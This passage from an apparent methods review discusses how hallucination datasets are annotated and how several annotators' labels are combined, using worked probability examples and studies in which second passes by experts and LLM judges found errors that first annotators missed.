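A person may delete a whole sentence to fix one fact, so more deletions don't necessarily mean more errors found. Participants from outside computer science deleted 25% more tokens than those with a computing background. The researchers suggest that the first group knew more about the topics, since many of the questions concerned history or art. The choice between Google and GPT-4o made no significant difference to the amount deleted.

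### Language models as span annotators

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, compared six models with people on three tasks. The task closest to hallucination labelling was finding errors in texts generated from data, such as weather forecasts. Crowdworkers had to pass a qualifying test, and 50 of 230 people did.

On this task, the best model, o3-mini, agreed with the crowdworkers at an F1 of 0.33 when the type of error had to match and 0.46 when it did not. The strongest models agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with one another. This was not a very high standard, since even seven of the researchers reached only 0.44 among themselves on 12 texts.

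The models apparently found real errors that the crowdworkers had missed or classified differently. When the researchers reviewed samples of the marks, they judged 49.5% of the models' marks and 45.3% of the crowdworkers' to be correct, though these figures are only roughly comparable because the models' sample also included propaganda and just one researcher judged each mark. The models' correct marks had only a 24% overlap with the crowdworkers' marks when the type of error had to match.

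Models were less successful in *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), an earlier study by the *HotelCheckSpan* team. It found them unreliable because they tended to mark far too much or far too little.

These studies used models that are now old, but boundaries were still a problem for a later model, GPT-5-mini. In tests by Huang and Lane, its spans overlapped with 74.9% of the 10,066 spans that people had marked. On average, the spans that were too long exceeded the human span by 23 words, and those that were too short were 31 words shorter.

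### What one person's spans leave unknown

If one person marked all the spans in a dataset, readers can't tell which ones another annotator would have drawn differently, so any count of hallucinated words is uncertain too. In the Sandberg answer, three annotators marked 15%, 21% and 79% of the words as hallucinated, although all three noticed the same mistake.

Unmarked text is ambiguous too, because the annotator may have checked it and found it correct, overlooked an error, or seen a knock-on error and decided not to mark it. Marks can also be mistaken. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify the 2,524 human spans that GPT-5-mini had missed entirely, and it classified 64% as human labelling errors. No expert checked those classifications, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

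Readers also can't tell what score a good detector should get. A second careful annotator might score no higher than an F1 of 0.50, even though that looks poor. *BAIT* treats agreement between people as the practical ceiling for models, and this can't be measured in a dataset with one annotator.

Turning the spans into yes/no labels for whole answers removes disagreement about where each span starts and ends, but the labels still depend on one person noticing the error.

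## Combining several annotators' labels into one

Most datasets publish one reference label per item, so a project with several annotators has to reduce their labels to one. The annotators can discuss disputed items, the researchers can count votes, or a statistical model can give more weight to annotators who seem more reliable. The choice of method affects which answers are labelled as hallucinated and what the published agreement figure means.

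### From pilot to final label

Klie and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot, in which a small team labels a few items, preferably difficult ones, to expose problems with the guidelines or the data. Annotators then label the real items in batches. After each batch, the researchers measure agreement, and if it is too low, they revise the guidelines, retrain the annotators or send the batch back. They decide the final labels only once a batch is good enough.

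*Halluverse-M^3* followed a short version of this workflow. After a training session, two annotators labelled each item separately so the researchers could calculate kappa. The two then reviewed the items they disagreed on together and agreed on a final label for each.

Researchers need to measure agreement before the annotators discuss their labels, because afterwards the figure mostly reflects how many disputes the annotators settled. Suppose two annotators disagree on 15 of 100 answers and have a kappa of 0.68. If they talk until they agree on every answer, kappa rises to 1. It would also rise to 1 if they had started with 45 disputes, or if the junior annotator had deferred every time.

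The effect can be large even when annotators discuss only some of the items. For *SummEval* (2020), a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including consistency with the article. Alpha was 0.41 in the first round. In the second round, the experts could see each other's scores and rechecked any that differed by more than two points from another expert's, and alpha rose to 0.71.

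The researchers acknowledged that the recheck could pull scores towards the average, and encouraged the experts to remain critical. The recheck also targeted large disagreements, which lower alpha the most because alpha squares the differences between numerical scores. If three experts give 5, 5 and 1, the squared differences between the pairs add up to 32. If the third expert raises the 1 to a 4, the total falls to 2.

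*OpinSummEval* (2023), a dataset of rated opinion summaries, let annotators discuss and refine the guidelines between rounds but forbade them to share specific scores, "to avoid false agreement". This rule protects the independence of their ratings. Batches with a kappa below 0.61 went back for another round. Some may have passed on a later attempt partly by luck, which would make the final agreement figures slightly too high.

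### What the FaithBench figures mean

In a pilot of 30 summaries for *FaithBench*, Bao and colleagues found that many passages used European sports terms the annotators didn't know and that others contradicted themselves. They removed such passages and divided the remaining 800 summaries into 16 batches. During the main round they found more unusable passages, some containing stray image captions or advertisements, and they finished with 660 summaries.

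Eleven people labelled the data, with two or three on each batch. Alpha was sometimes as low as 0 in the first round, but the three figures that Bao and colleagues publish appear to come from after the discussion:

| Labels compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent / unwanted | 0.748 |
| Consistent or benign / unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign / questionable / unwanted | 0.58 |

The first figure leaves out the two borderline labels, benign and questionable, so it shows only that annotators who had talked to each other mostly agreed about clear cases. Alpha falls as the comparison includes more of the borderline labels. The last figure, which covers all four labels, is below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires even for tentative conclusions.

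To test detectors, Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated, and consistent and benign ones as not hallucinated. None of the comparisons above groups the labels this way, so readers don't know how well the annotators agreed on the labels used to score the detectors.

The grouping also affects how the models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest hallucination rate of ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted (49%), but it was joint seventh when questionable and benign ones counted too (84%).

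A new team using the same guidelines would need the first-round figures to know what agreement to expect, but Bao and colleagues give only the lowest. They also don't fully explain how they arrived at one label when annotators still disagreed after the discussion. They classify each summary by its most severe label, which may mean the most severe label any annotator gave.

### Majority votes and single marks

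Voting works well when annotators are usually right and make different mistakes. Suppose three annotators each judge an answer correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such annotators, the majority would be right 94.2% of the time.

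By the same arithmetic, a majority vote catches fewer hallucinations than a single annotator when each annotator misses most of them. If three annotators each independently notice 30% of hallucinations, the chance that at least two notice a given one is only 21.6%, while the chance that at least one does is 65.7% (1 − 0.7³).

Annotators like these can still look accurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, and each annotator catches 30 of them and wrongly marks 5% of the correct answers. Each annotator is then right about 88.5% of all answers. The rule for combining their marks makes a large difference:

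| An answer counts as hallucinated if | Hallucinations caught, out of 100 | Correct answers wrongly marked, out of 900 | Reported hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator, working alone, marks it | 30 | 45 | 7.5% |
| At least two of three mark it | 22 | 7 | 2.8% |
| Any of three marks it | 66 | 128 | 19.4% |
| All three mark it | 3 | 0 | 0.3% |

The true rate is 10%, and none of the rules produces that figure. Majority voting removes most of the false alarms but labels 78 hallucinations as correct. The any-mark rule finds three times as many hallucinations, but two-thirds of the answers it flags are correct. It is more useful for choosing answers for a careful review, which here would cover 194 answers instead of 1,000.

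In practice, majority voting may improve accuracy less than it would if annotators' mistakes were independent. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people chose the better of two summaries. One person's choice matched a researcher's 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three people matched it 77% of the time. If the researchers had always been right and the others' mistakes had been independent, the majority would have matched about 81% of the time. Shared mistakes could explain the shortfall, but so could inconsistency among the researchers, who agreed with one another only 73% of the time on one set of comparisons.

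### Shared blind spots

Suppose each annotator is again right 80% of the time, but 10% of the answers fool everyone, perhaps because they depend on a fact that nobody on the project knows. The annotators' other mistakes are independent. The table compares this case, in which half of each annotator's mistakes are shared, with the two extremes:

| Annotators' mistakes | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right | Two annotators agree |
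|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 89.6% | 94.2% | 68% |
| Half shared | 86.9% | 89.0% | 82% |
| All shared | 80% | 80% | 100% |

When half of the mistakes are shared, adding annotators cannot raise the accuracy of the majority label above 90%. As annotators share more of their mistakes, they agree more and voting becomes less useful, so a project with excellent agreement may gain very little from its second and third annotators.

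A shared misreading of the task has the same effect. Three annotators who judged faithfulness instead of factual correctness would all flag correct answers that add details. When Valjakka and colleagues removed such details from automatically labelled answers, the share of correct answers flagged by mistake fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

### One doubter or a majority

*TRUE* (2022) converts 11 datasets to yes/no labels and uses different rules for two sets of news summaries. It labels a *SummEval* summary consistent only if all three experts scored its consistency 5 out of 5, so one score of 4 is enough to label it hallucinated.

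The other set, QAGS, comes from *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020). Three people judged each sentence separately. *TRUE* takes the majority vote on each sentence and counts the summary as consistent if every sentence passes.

The rule for *SummEval* can label fully consistent summaries as hallucinated. If each expert independently gives such a summary a 5 95% of the time, all three do so only 86% of the time, so the rule would count about one in seven of these summaries as hallucinated. A majority rule would count fewer than one in 100.

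QAGS takes a majority vote on each sentence, which can hide objections. Suppose a summary has three sentences and each of the three annotators objects to a different one. Every sentence passes by two votes to one, so the summary counts as consistent, although all three annotators found something wrong with it.

*TRUE* labels 18.4% of the *SummEval* summaries as hallucinated, compared with 51.9% of the QAGS summaries of articles from the same news sources, CNN and the Daily Mail. The rules for combining labels are unlikely to explain this gap, because *SummEval* has the lower rate even though one annotator's doubt is enough to count a summary as hallucinated. The summaries themselves probably matter more. All the QAGS summaries came from one system, and when the *SummEval* experts rated that system for consistency, only two others scored lower.

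*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes the people who labelled QAGS as experts, but the original researchers recruited them on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. The researchers also told the annotators to mark ungrammatical sentences as inconsistent. A vote among the three annotators cannot remove errors caused by that instruction, because all of them were following it.

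Even the same rule can produce different results. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) and *TRUE* both required a 5 from every annotator, but *SummaC* reports that 90.6% of the *SummEval* summaries were consistent, while *TRUE* reports 81.6%. *SummaC* lists 1,700 summaries and *TRUE* lists 1,600, but even if all 100 extra summaries were consistent, the share in *TRUE* would rise only to about 83%. Neither paper explains the difference. Klie and colleagues recommend publishing every annotator's labels along with the final ones, which would let readers apply the rule themselves and find such discrepancies.

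Some majority votes include labels from models as well as people. When Atasoy and colleagues relabelled parts of both datasets, two adjudicators discussed the items on which they disagreed. If they still disagreed, the majority of five labels decided: one from each adjudicator, one from each of two models, and the original label. On these items, which people found hardest to settle, the adjudicators' votes cancelled out, so the models' label was used if they agreed, and otherwise the original label stood.

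### Weighting annotators by their reliability

A majority vote treats all annotators as equally reliable. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's reliability from the labels themselves. With yes/no labels, it works like this:

1. Start with provisional labels, such as the majority votes.
2. Use them to estimate the prevalence of hallucination, the share of hallucinations that each annotator catches and the share of correct answers that each annotator passes.
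3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each answer is hallucinated.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the provisional labels, until the results stop changing.

When there are more than two labels, each annotator has a confusion matrix. This table gives the probability that the annotator chooses each label for each possible true label (*CrowdAgent*, 2025).

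Suppose the estimated prevalence is 10%. Annotator A catches 90% of hallucinations and passes 98% of correct answers, while B and C each catch 30% and pass 95%. Only A marks a particular answer. The calculation compares how likely this pattern is under each explanation:

hallucinated: 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0441

correct: 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0162

The probability that the answer is hallucinated is 0.0441 / (0.0441 + 0.0162), or 73%, so the method uses A's label instead of the majority's. If B and C mark an answer as hallucinated and A doesn't, the probability is 29%, and the method uses A's label again.

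This calculation again assumes that the annotators make mistakes independently. If B and C had learned the same wrong rule, their labels would keep matching, and the method could rate them as more reliable than A.

The method also needs at least three annotators per item, unless the researchers have other information about the true labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two annotators, both language models, so it used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled videos, used a trusted subset with five annotations per item. It also started the model with the assumption that its in-house experts were reliable, so the model's estimate of their reliability partly reflects that assumption.

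In simulations reported in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the method beat majority voting by 8.7 to 10.8 percentage points when annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. But the simulated annotators voted independently, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when annotators tend to miss the same cases.

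The label probabilities are useful even when the final labels match the majority vote. *EmoS* (2026), a dataset of labelled emotions, flagged items as difficult or low-quality if their most likely label had a probability below 0.8, which was true of 9.4% of items. Hallucination projects could send such items for review.

A related method, GLAD, also estimates how easy each item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula:

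probability of a right label = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × ease))

An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, but only 55% of the time on an item with an ease of 0.1. Agreement between two able annotators is therefore weaker evidence that their label is correct when the item is hard.

Dataset builders rarely use any of these methods. Klie and colleagues found only two papers that used Dawid and Skene's method and one that used a similar method, MACE, to filter out spammers. Another paper tried a probabilistic method but got better results from majority voting. Of the projects that needed a way to combine labels, 34% used majority voting, 14% had someone decide each label by hand, and 46% did not clearly report what they did. Many hallucination projects have only two annotators per item, so they cannot use Dawid and Skene's method without outside information.

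### Is disagreement noise or information?

Voting and reliability estimates both assume that each item has one correct label. If that is true, disagreement can indicate annotation errors, as *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) points out, and a project should find and settle the disputes.

Other researchers argue that some disputes have no single right answer. They use the term human label variation, from a 2022 article by Barbara Plank. According to *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement can reflect real ambiguity or differences between annotators. As Atasoy and colleagues summarise it, Plank argues that researchers should model this variation instead of suppressing it. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that combined labels can reproduce the majority's view, and discusses two alternatives: keeping every annotator's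 label, or publishing the share of annotators who chose each label.

The argument is strongest for subjective tasks such as identifying hate speech, where people's backgrounds affect what they find offensive. Whether a passage supports a summary is usually less subjective, but some cases are borderline. In one example from the *FaithBench* guidelines, a train is 2 hours 45 minutes late and a summary says "almost 3 hours", which the guidelines call questionable.

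Two other examples show how hard it can be to separate benign hallucinations from unwanted ones. One passage gave the number of cases confirmed in China and other countries by late February 2020 without mentioning a disease, and the published label for "cases of the disease" in the summary is unwanted. Another passage did not mention that *Finding Dory* is a film, and the published label for "the film" is benign. Both summaries add something that most readers would infer, and another team could easily have given them the same label.

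Some of this variation comes from differences between the annotators themselves. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that annotators differed in how often they chose each label, which suggests that ambiguous items are not the only cause of disagreement. When annotators differ in this way, the result of a three-person vote depends partly on whom the project recruited.

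However, many disputes are oversights. In another example from the *FaithBench* guidelines, a passage gives the weight of goldfish as 1 pound and that of koi as up to 2 pounds, but a summary gives koi the weight of goldfish. An annotator who passes this summary has probably missed the mistake rather than taken a different view of hallucination. Bao and colleagues also attribute their low first-round agreement to oversights.

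Publishing the share of annotators who marked an answer does not separate oversights from differences of opinion. The Mu-SHROOM competition also used this share to score detectors. If three annotators each independently notice 30% of hallucinations, 44% of the hallucinations get exactly one mark and 34% get none. A reader who assumes that one mark out of three means an answer is debatable would misjudge many clear errors.

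Asking annotators for their reasons is a better way to tell errors from legitimate variation. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators explain each label and later judge whether each pair of label and explanation was valid. They define variation as different labels given for valid reasons, and an error as a label given for an invalid reason. GPT-4 found errors better than the other automatic systems they tested, but worse than people did.

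Their annotators compared pairs of sentences, but the procedure would also work for hallucinations. An annotator who passed the summary about the train could validly explain that "people normally round 2 hours 45 minutes to almost 3 hours." An annotator who wrote "the passage says koi weigh 1 pound" would be wrong, and would probably withdraw that reason after rereading the passage. The annotators for *FaithBench* added notes only to the spans they marked. They did not have to explain why they left other text unmarked, and any hallucination they overlooked would be in that text. Asking both sides to explain their labels on disputed items alone would fill this gap with a modest amount of extra work.

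Having annotators relabel disputed items a few weeks later can also help. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes the label annotators believe is right from how reliably they express that belief. Someone who overlooked the koi's weight may well notice it the second time, while someone who objects to rounding will probably object again. This test is weaker than asking for reasons, because an annotator who doesn't know a fact will also repeat their label.

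For hallucination datasets, it makes sense to correct the oversights first and then keep only the remaining disputes as variation. The "benign" and "questionable" labels in *FaithBench* are one way to record such disputes, but agreement on them was low, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they need better categories.

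## Errors that first annotators miss and second passes find

An agreement figure cannot show how many errors every annotator missed. To estimate that number, researchers have to search the same texts again, using other people or software, and have someone judge whether each possible error they find is real. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) did this with chatbot answers to medical questions and found that first-pass annotators typically missed about four errors in five, although that share depends on who does the judging and what counts as an error.

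### The design of MDHJudgments

Their dataset, MDHJudgments, contains 541 answers from three chatbots to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. For 140 of the answers, the prompt included an instruction to insert a factual error. The researchers split each answer into sections at its line breaks, which gave about eight sections per answer.

Eight medical experts, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers did the first pass. For each section containing a claim, they recorded any errors, meaning factual mistakes or misjudged certainty, risk or urgency. At least two people labelled each of 1,741 of these sections. OpenAI's GPT-5 then read the sections with claims as an LLM judge. Its prompt contained a statement that errors were fairly rare and an instruction to report one only when very confident.

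Adjudicators reviewed 834 sections, nearly all of them because earlier labels conflicted:

| Why the section went to adjudication | Sections |
|---|---|
| First-pass annotators disagreed | 402 |
| Only the judge found an error | 389 |
| The chatbot's prompt had asked for an error, but nobody found one | 35 |
| First-pass annotators found an error, but the judge did not | 8 |

Each of these sections went to medical experts and fact-checkers for adjudication, usually one of each. The 21 medical experts answered from what they already knew, while the 156 fact-checkers had to look for a published source that supported or refuted the section.

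In one case, a parent asked whether a teenager's greasy stools meant that treatment wasn't working. A section of the answer listed Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as other possible causes. The judge objected that ulcerative colitis does not typically cause greasy stools. The medical expert had at first seen no error, but agreed after reading the objection and called the error major.

### What the first pass missed

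Pairs of first-pass annotators gave a section the same label 85% of the time, but alpha was only 0.15 for sections and 0.16 for ratings of whole answers. Almost all the agreement came from sections where neither annotator marked an error. Out of 13,217 pairs of labels, both annotators marked an error in 313 and only one did in 2,045. When one annotator marked an error, another also marked it only 23% of the time. The annotators unanimously marked an error in six of the 1,741 sections.

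These figures could mean that annotators raised many false alarms or that they missed many errors. To find out which, Cecil and Freedman built two sets of reference labels. Both keep the first-pass label where nothing conflicted and use a ruling elsewhere, from the medical experts in one set and from the fact-checkers in the other. Precision is the share of marked sections that the reference counts as errors, and recall is the share of the reference's errors that were marked:

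| | Precision (experts) | Recall (experts) | Precision (fact-checkers) | Recall (fact-checkers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual first-pass annotators | 87% | 21% | 75% | 20% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 90% | 71% | 90% | 80% |

The first-pass marks were mostly right, so most of the disagreement came from missed errors. A dataset labelled once by such an annotator would understate how often chatbots err. For every 100 errors in the experts' reference, the annotator would correctly mark 21 and wrongly mark about three sections that contain no error, so the reported error rate would be about a quarter of the reference's rate.

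Measured against the experts' rulings, medical experts had the lowest recall, at 12%, compared with 22% for students and 37% for AI researchers. The three groups labelled different sections, so these figures are not directly comparable. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the gap may have arisen because the researchers and students had to find at least one source for each answer, while the medical experts could rely on memory. If they are right, looking things up may matter as much as expertise, which weakens the case for relying on one expert who labels from memory.

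Some of the missed errors were major. During adjudication, medical experts reported a major error in 35% of their judgments before reading anyone's comments. Ratings of whole answers also did not reflect many errors. Most answers with at least three sections and the highest possible accuracy rating had an error in at least one section.

### How far the adjudicators agreed

Some sections went to two adjudicators of the same kind:

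| | Both found an error | Neither did | They disagreed | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of medical experts | 90 | 2 | 22 | 81% | 0.05 |
| Pairs of fact-checkers | 118 | 19 | 66 | 67% | about 0.15 |

The experts agreed more often than the fact-checkers but had a lower alpha. This is the same prevalence problem that arises when errors are rare, except that errors were the common label in this pool. The paired experts found an error 89% of the time, and two people marking errors at random at that rate would agree on about 80% of sections.

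Agreement was poor on the rarer ruling, that a flagged section was a false alarm. When one expert made this ruling, the other agreed only 15% of the time. Among fact-checkers, the figure was 37%. This ruling is therefore much less dependable than a ruling that an error is real.

Only one medical expert ruled on each of the other 720 sections. If second experts had disagreed at the same rate, they would have disputed about 139 of those rulings. Adjudication reduced the number of missed errors, but most of the final labels still depend on one person's judgment.

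Matching labels can also hide a disagreement. One answer said that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of the standard calorie intake, and it also described some products wrongly. Both adjudicators found a major error, but they disagreed about the calorie claim. The fact-checker cited a hospital leaflet saying that many teenagers with the disease need 30–50% more calories than others. The medical expert thought many children do need two to three times the usual intake, and objected to other parts of the section.

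### Comparing groups of annotators

Ordinary agreement coefficients treat all annotators as one group. To compare two groups, Cecil and Freedman used cross-replication reliability, a method from Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo's *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021). Wong et al. had crowdworkers in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur label the same videos of facial expressions to find out how well the three groups agreed.

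Their coefficient, cross-kappa, considers only pairs with one label from each group:

cross-kappa = 1 − Do / De

Do is the share of label pairs across the two groups that differ when both labels belong to the same item, and De is the share that differ when the labels can come from any items. If one of three first-pass annotators and both experts mark an error in a section, two of the six pairs match and four differ. When each group has only one label per item, cross-kappa equals Cohen's kappa.

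The results for the 834 adjudicated sections were:

| Groups compared | Agreement | Cross-kappa | Only the first found an error | Only the second did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass and medical experts | 27% | about 0 | 3% | 70% |
| First pass and fact-checkers | 32% | about 0 | 5% | 64% |
| Judge and medical experts | 72% | 0.23 | 7% | 21% |
| Judge and fact-checkers | 77% | 0.40 | 9% | 14% |
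| Medical experts and fact-checkers | 73% | 0.18 | 18% | 9% |

The choice of sections partly explains why the first-pass annotators appear to do so badly in the first two rows. Of the 834 sections, 389 were chosen from those in which no first-pass annotator had found an error. Agreement would be much higher on ordinary sections, because most of them contain nothing that any annotator would flag.

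Disagreement within a group also lowers cross-kappa. Wong and colleagues therefore offer a normalised version, which divides cross-kappa by the square root of the product of the two groups' own agreement coefficients. A value of 1 means the groups differ from each other no more than their internal disagreements would predict.

For the medical experts and fact-checkers, this gives 0.18 / √(0.05 × 0.15), or about 2.1, which is more than twice the value for a perfect match. The likely cause is the experts' alpha of 0.05, which comes from only 114 sections and is too uncertain to divide by (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.27). The simpler percentages are more informative here. Experts and fact-checkers agreed on 73% of sections, which lies between the 81% for pairs of experts and the 67% for pairs of fact-checkers. The individual who judged a section may therefore matter as much as their profession.

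### How the judge's precision rose from 2% to 90%

If the researchers had stopped after the first pass and kept only the 1,339 sections on which all annotators agreed, the reference would have contained six agreed errors. The judge found five of them but also flagged well over 200 sections that every annotator had passed. Its precision against this reference was 2%, and a reader would have concluded that the judge was useless.

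The same judge output has a precision of 90% when measured against either adjudicated reference. The figure changed because adjudicators ruled that most of the apparent false alarms were real errors, and because the disputed sections, where errors were common, were put back in the test.

Part of the rise comes from the judge's role in choosing what the adjudicators saw. They reviewed its flags, so a real error that it found could enter the reference, while another detector's new finding could not. To measure this advantage, Cecil and Freedman ran the same prompt nine more times with GPT-5 and nine times with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Against the medical experts' reference, the results were:

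| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-5 output | 90% | 71% |
| New GPT-5 runs (median) | 82% | 67% |
| Gemini runs (median) | 83% | 59% |

Precision fell by eight points between the first two rows, although the model and prompt were the same. In the new runs, a flag on a section that nobody had adjudicated counted as a false alarm, even if the error was real. The original 90% is therefore too high, and the 82% may be too low. Both are far above 2%, so the main finding still holds.

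### Why the number of missed errors is uncertain

The count could be too low because nobody adjudicated the sections that the first-pass annotators and the judge had all passed, apart from the 35 in which the researchers expected an inserted error. Any error in the unadjudicated sections still counts as correct text. Because the adjudicators otherwise reviewed only disputed sections, nobody knows how well they would agree on a random sample.

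The count could also be too high, partly because of the form the medical experts filled in. They read in its first question that some reviewers had noticed issues with the section. After answering, they categorised those reviewers' comments. Anyone who had found no error, or had wanted to do more research, then had to judge the section again, "assuming the comments are correct". Experts who had already found an error did not get this question, although they could go back and change their answer. This made it easier for comments to add errors to the count than to remove them.

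The form also described the comments as the work of reviewers who had researched the section, although GPT-5 had written about half of them. Experts reported an error in 65% of their judgments before considering the comments and in 85% afterwards. Some of that increase is surely justified, as in the ulcerative colitis example, but an expert who accepts a comment by assuming it is correct has not confirmed it.

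The adjudicators also used a broader definition of error. The first annotators were told that checking references was not part of their task, and their section labels did not cover missing information. Among the sections in which medical experts found an error, 21% had at least one comment about citations and 22% had one about missing information. Some of the errors that the first annotators missed were therefore ones they had been told not to look for. These percentages can't simply be subtracted, because a section could have several kinds of comment.

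These problems make the 20% recall a rough estimate. They probably don't account for most of the missing errors, because the medical experts found errors in nearly two-thirds of cases before considering the comments.

### The MedExpert re-check

Cecil and Freedman also tested MedExpert, an existing dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy, maternal health and young adults' mental health. They took 124 sections on which GPT-5 disagreed with the published labels and sent them to medical experts:

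| Who had found an error | Sections | Adjudicator found an error | Adjudicator found none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the judge | 65 | 51 (78%) | 14 |
| Only the MedExpert annotators | 59 | 32 (54%) | 27 |

The 78% applies only to sections that the judge had flagged and the annotators had not, so it is not the share of MedExpert's labels that are wrong. The second row contains 32 confirmed errors that people had found and the judge had missed.

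Some of the new errors were minor. One answer described a patient lying with her feet in stirrups for amniocentesis, a test in which a doctor takes fluid from the womb through the abdomen. Stirrups are not typical, but the mistake is unlikely to hurt anyone. But another section described mild bleeding after the test as normal, and the adjudicator called this a major error.

MedExpert's annotators were looking for errors that could cause clinical harm, so they may have noticed the stirrups error and decided not to mark it. Cecil and Freedman warn against reading their re-check as an audit under MedExpert's own definition. The re-check is better evidence that the published labels are incomplete as a count of all factual errors.

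### The re-adjudication of QAGS-C and SummEval

*SummEval* had three expert scores per summary, and QAGS had three crowdworkers' labels per sentence. Atasoy and colleagues tested whether language models would still find errors in such data. They ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on *SummEval* and on QAGS-C, the part of QAGS with CNN and Daily Mail articles. They collected the summaries for which the two models' labels and the dataset label did not all match. Two of the researchers adjudicated all 41 such cases from QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 from *SummEval*.

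When both models agreed with each other but not with the dataset, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases (71%) for QAGS-C and in 55 of 63 (87%) for *SummEval*. The pattern is clearer when the two datasets are combined and the cases are split by what the models had concluded:

| Conflict | Cases | Adjudicators sided with the model or models |
|---|---|---|
| Both models flagged a hallucination, the dataset did not | 44 | 43 |
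| Neither model flagged one, the dataset did | 40 | 27 |
| One model alone flagged one | 34 | 29 |
| One model alone did not flag one | 23 | 1 |

The adjudicators accepted 72 of the models' 78 flags but only 28 of their 63 clearances, so they were not simply trusting the models. They judged that 107 of the 141 cases contained a hallucination. The original annotators may have overlooked errors, but the adjudicators may also have used a stricter definition, since they had no shared guidelines and relied on their own ideas of what a hallucination is.

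Another possible explanation is that the models' reasons persuaded the adjudicators. They saw the dataset label without any supporting argument, while each model's answer came with a reason and, for a flag, the exact words in question. A specific objection can help a reader notice a real error, but it can also make a harmless paraphrase look suspicious. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may have influenced the decisions. They could have tested this by hiding the explanations in some cases, or by adding convincing explanations for errors that did not exist.

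The choice of cases also favours the models. Atasoy and colleagues re-checked cases where both models disagreed with the dataset, and a re-check of these can only raise the models' scores. They assumed that all unanimous labels were correct, although correcting a label that both models had matched would lower their scores.

On QAGS-C, Gemini's accuracy rose from 87.7% to 96.2% (226 of 235) after adjudication. But 194 of the 235 labels were unanimous and nobody checked them. If 5% of those were wrong, Gemini would have about ten more mistakes and its accuracy would be about 92%, cutting the gain in half. The new accuracy figures for *SummEval* depend on the assumption that the 142 conflicts without a ruling would have turned out like the first 100.

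### Can a language model be the second annotator?

A language model is an attractive second annotator because it is cheap and can relabel a whole dataset without tiring. In MDHJudgments, GPT-5 found many errors that the human annotators had missed. But it found no error in about 25% of the adjudicated sections where medical experts did, so it worked better as an addition to the first pass than as a replacement for it.

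A model and a human annotator can agree and both be wrong. For example, if the model learned a common medical myth from the web and the annotator believes it too, both will label a sentence that repeats the myth as accurate.

The risk is greater when both annotators are models, especially related ones. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to label names, dates, citations and similar details in chatbot answers. Replacing those labels with Claude Opus 4's on 224 test answers barely changed the detectors' scores, but the researchers did not report how often the two models' labels matched. Two sets of labels can differ on many details and still produce similar scores if the differences roughly cancel out.

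Their other checks are more informative about the labels. A person who could not see Sonnet's labels agreed with 84% of them in a sample of 50. This sample contained only details Sonnet had picked out, so it could not reveal errors Sonnet had skipped. The researchers therefore inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. Sonnet caught 729 of them (80.6%), but it also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details it examined.

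At those rates, if ten of 100 details were false, Sonnet would flag about eight of them and 14 of the 90 true ones, so most of its flags would be wrong. One cause may be a rule that labels a detail hallucinated when Sonnet finds too little information to decide. Opus could follow the same rule and read the same search results, so agreement between the two models is more a test of stability than an independent second opinion.

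A model from another company is a better choice, but it may not be independent, because different companies train on much of the same text. A person still has to settle the disagreements, preferably before seeing either annotator's explanation.

### Tests for replacing annotators

Two formal tests address a narrower question, which is whether a model matches a group of annotators about as well as one of its members does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items:

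1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, compare how well the model and that annotator match the remaining annotators.
3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test statistically whether the model is ahead, after subtracting an allowance from the person's share. The allowance is 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts.
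5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The 20-point allowance is generous, and reflects the fact that a model costs less than an expert. If the model does at least as well as the expert on 80% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 90%, the expert is better by 10 points, but the model can still win the comparison if there are enough items.

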